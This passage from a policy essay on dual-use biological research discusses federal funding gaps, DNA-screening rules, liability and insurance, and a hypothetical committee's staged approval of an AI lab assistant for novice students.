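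The United States Government acknowledges the gap in a footnote, saying that stopping all such research would take further legislation. CIDRAP reported that an interagency group will consider rules for privately funded work. Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly introduced bills to create an independent agency that, according to the Washington Examiner, would review risky projects before they received federal money from any department. This would take decisions away from the agencies that fund the research, but it would still leave out projects that need no federal money.

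Two related sets of rules also apply only where there is federal funding. NIH has proposed extending its biosafety rules from genetic engineering to a much wider range of biological hazards, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) promises a stronger role for biosafety committees. The new rules would still be a condition of NIH funding. Starting in July 2027, federally funded scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the national screening policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to cover other buyers and notes that the legal text already exists.

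Another gap, which matters more for non-experts, is that the government's list of seven outcomes does not include making a technique easy enough for beginners. All seven concern what happens to a biological agent or its hosts, such as an agent becoming more contagious or harder to treat. Applicants who want to simplify a laboratory technique could probably state truthfully that they are not proposing dangerous gain-of-function research, and the national board might never see their proposal.

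### Is present-day research unethical?

Some ethicists argue that the failures are so serious that dual-use research of concern, as now practiced, may be unethical. They reason that no single safeguard is reliable, so acceptable research needs several that cover one another's gaps. Researchers, employers, funders, journals, professional societies, governments and the international community all have duties. If few of them fulfill these duties, the research lacks the protection it needs to be acceptable.

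There is evidence of weaknesses in nearly every safeguard. Few life scientists have had biosafety training or think about their own research in those terms, and junior scientists may not know they have any responsibilities. Few journals have guidance on the subject or editors with experience of it. Universities have committees for research on animals and human subjects, but very few have one for dual-use research. Only a few governments have policies, and these tend to cover only listed agents. The Biological Weapons Convention is short of money and staff.

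All this is good evidence that the safeguards are patchy, but it is not enough to show that the research is unethical. Suppose five independent safeguards each catch half of all dangerous projects, so that about 3% get past all five. If two of the safeguards don't exist, 12.5% get through, which is four times as many. That is a serious failure of the system, but a project that was well worth its danger does not become wrong because a journal has no policy. The ethicists partly accept this, since they take no position on any particular project and say only that present practice "may" be unethical.

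They also treat the many proposals for reform as a sign that the reformers find the present risk unacceptable, but someone can want to reduce a risk while still finding it acceptable. They concede that there is little research on how well the various parties are prepared. Most of their evidence is about training, policies and committees, and hardly any is about how often dangerous projects get through.

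A research group that can't rely on its journal or its government to check its work has to do more of the checking itself. In the same way, a doctor in a hospital without a pharmacist has to check her prescriptions more carefully, though she does nothing wrong by prescribing. Some projects are acceptable only if other people later control access to the result or keep part of it secret. The ethicists are right about these projects, and a group should not start one if those people are unlikely to do so.

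One of their invented cases also shows that safeguards may not be independent, which the calculation with five safeguards leaves out. A virologist worries about a project and asks the university's biosafety committee to review it. The committee has little time and no training in dual use, and approves the study without consulting anyone. The virologist takes the approval as a sign that there was nothing to worry about, although the project was never properly reviewed, and a journal publishes the results without another check. A committee can reduce this danger by stating what it did not examine.

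### Liability and insurance

Review works only if people take it seriously, and the threat of having to pay for the harm might encourage them to. But a catastrophe would cost far more than any research group owns, which weakens that threat. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company with $100 million in assets is considering a project that would earn it $500,000 but add a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million, twice the profit. However, the company can lose at most its $100 million, so its own expected loss is only $10,000, and the project still makes financial sense for it.

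Compulsory insurance would help somewhat. If the law required $1 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $100,000. The insurer would have a reason to inspect the laboratory and charge less for a safer design, but the project would still be profitable. Insuring the full $10 billion would cost $1 million and make the project unprofitable, but an insurer might be hard to find, since there are almost no past cases to base a price on and a single claim could bankrupt the insurer.

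Misuse is also hard to trace to a particular piece of research, though this may be easier for some AI models than for scientific papers. A company that runs a model as a service can record what people ask it, whereas anyone can read a published method without leaving a record. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) discusses liability for the biological risks of AI models separately, and treats tracing an attack to its source as a deterrent.

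Liability is more useful when a court can establish wrongdoing before a disaster. The July 2026 policy tells agencies to make grant recipients confirm that their compliance is "material" to the government's payment decisions. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement to obtain a grant may have to pay three times the government's loss, even without proof that the research led to an attack. An employee who exposes the fraud can receive a share of that money.

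But the threat of a lawsuit can also make people keep quiet, since a concern they put in writing might later be used as evidence that they knew about the danger. Zhang recommends a culture in which staff can report errors and concerns without disproportionate punishment. A funder could support this by treating people who promptly report a problem much more leniently than those who conceal one.

### One proposal from start to finish

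Suppose the imaginary committee receives a proposal for an AI assistant that watches students' laboratory work through a phone camera and tells them what went wrong. The applicants want to help colleges with too few instructors. They would use only harmless materials and are asking for $2 million over three years. The July 2026 policy would not restrict the project even if the money were federal, because the work is computational and does not alter any organism.

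On the application form, the team must say who will be able to do something new because of the project. They answer that beginners will learn in weeks what now takes them months. That is the project's purpose, but it is also a reason for the committee to look further, since many novices fail because they have no one to explain their mistakes.

The committee's chair asks the institute's biosafety committee whether the trials with students would be safe. The biosafety committee approves the trials but adds in writing that it has not considered misuse, so that nobody mistakes its approval for a general clearance.

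The chair also consults two outsiders. One trains laboratory technicians, and the chair asks him how much of his judgment the assistant would replace. He thinks an assistant limited to standard exercises would replace only his routine advice, but one able to diagnose unfamiliar failures could do much of a mentor's job. The other is a government biosecurity adviser. She cannot discuss the evidence, but she can tell the chair that only the general version would worry her.

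The committee then asks the team whether the limited version would be good enough. The team estimates that 40 standard exercises make up nine-tenths of what the colleges teach. The committee agrees to fund an assistant that covers only those exercises, refuses other requests and runs on the institute's own computers. The committee will pay in two stages, and it writes down what would change its decision.

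| What happens | What the committee does |
|---|---|
| The assistant also helps beginners with exercises outside the agreed 40 | Withholds the second payment until the team fixes the problem |
| The team wants to publish the model so that anyone can alter it | Treats this as a new proposal |
| Someone else releases an equally good assistant without limits | Asks whether the limits still protect anyone |
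| The colleges find the limited version useless | Considers ending the project before it considers removing the limits |

Before the second payment, the team has to compare how beginners with the assistant and beginners with only the internet perform on harmless exercises outside the agreed 40. The committee decides in advance that a small trial that finds no clear difference will not count as proof of safety. Even the American trial of novices was too small to rule out a substantial effect.

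The committee will review the project every year, before the second payment and before any wider release. If the assistant turns out to help with something it should refuse, the team must suspend the affected work and tell the chair within a day. The team must also ask before switching to a more capable AI model.

One member, a microbiologist, votes against the award. She thinks the limits will achieve little because other developers will copy the idea without them. Under the institute's formal process for dissent, she writes a page explaining her objection, the chair has to answer it in writing, and both documents go to the institute's trustees with the decision.

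She can also insist on one more outside opinion before the institute pays any money, which may delay the award by up to 30 days. She has no veto, because a committee whose members all had one would turn down a lot of good research. If she believes the chair is hiding a danger, she can speak in confidence to an ombudsperson outside the institute, and the institute may not remove her from the committee for doing so. Zhang recommends such channels, along with anonymous reporting.

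The extra opinion favours the award, and the project begins. The chair puts the microbiologist's objection on the agenda of every annual review. In the second year, another developer copies the design and releases an assistant without limits, as she predicted. The committee asks her to present her case again, and withholds the second payment while it decides whether the rest of the work would help students or imitators more.
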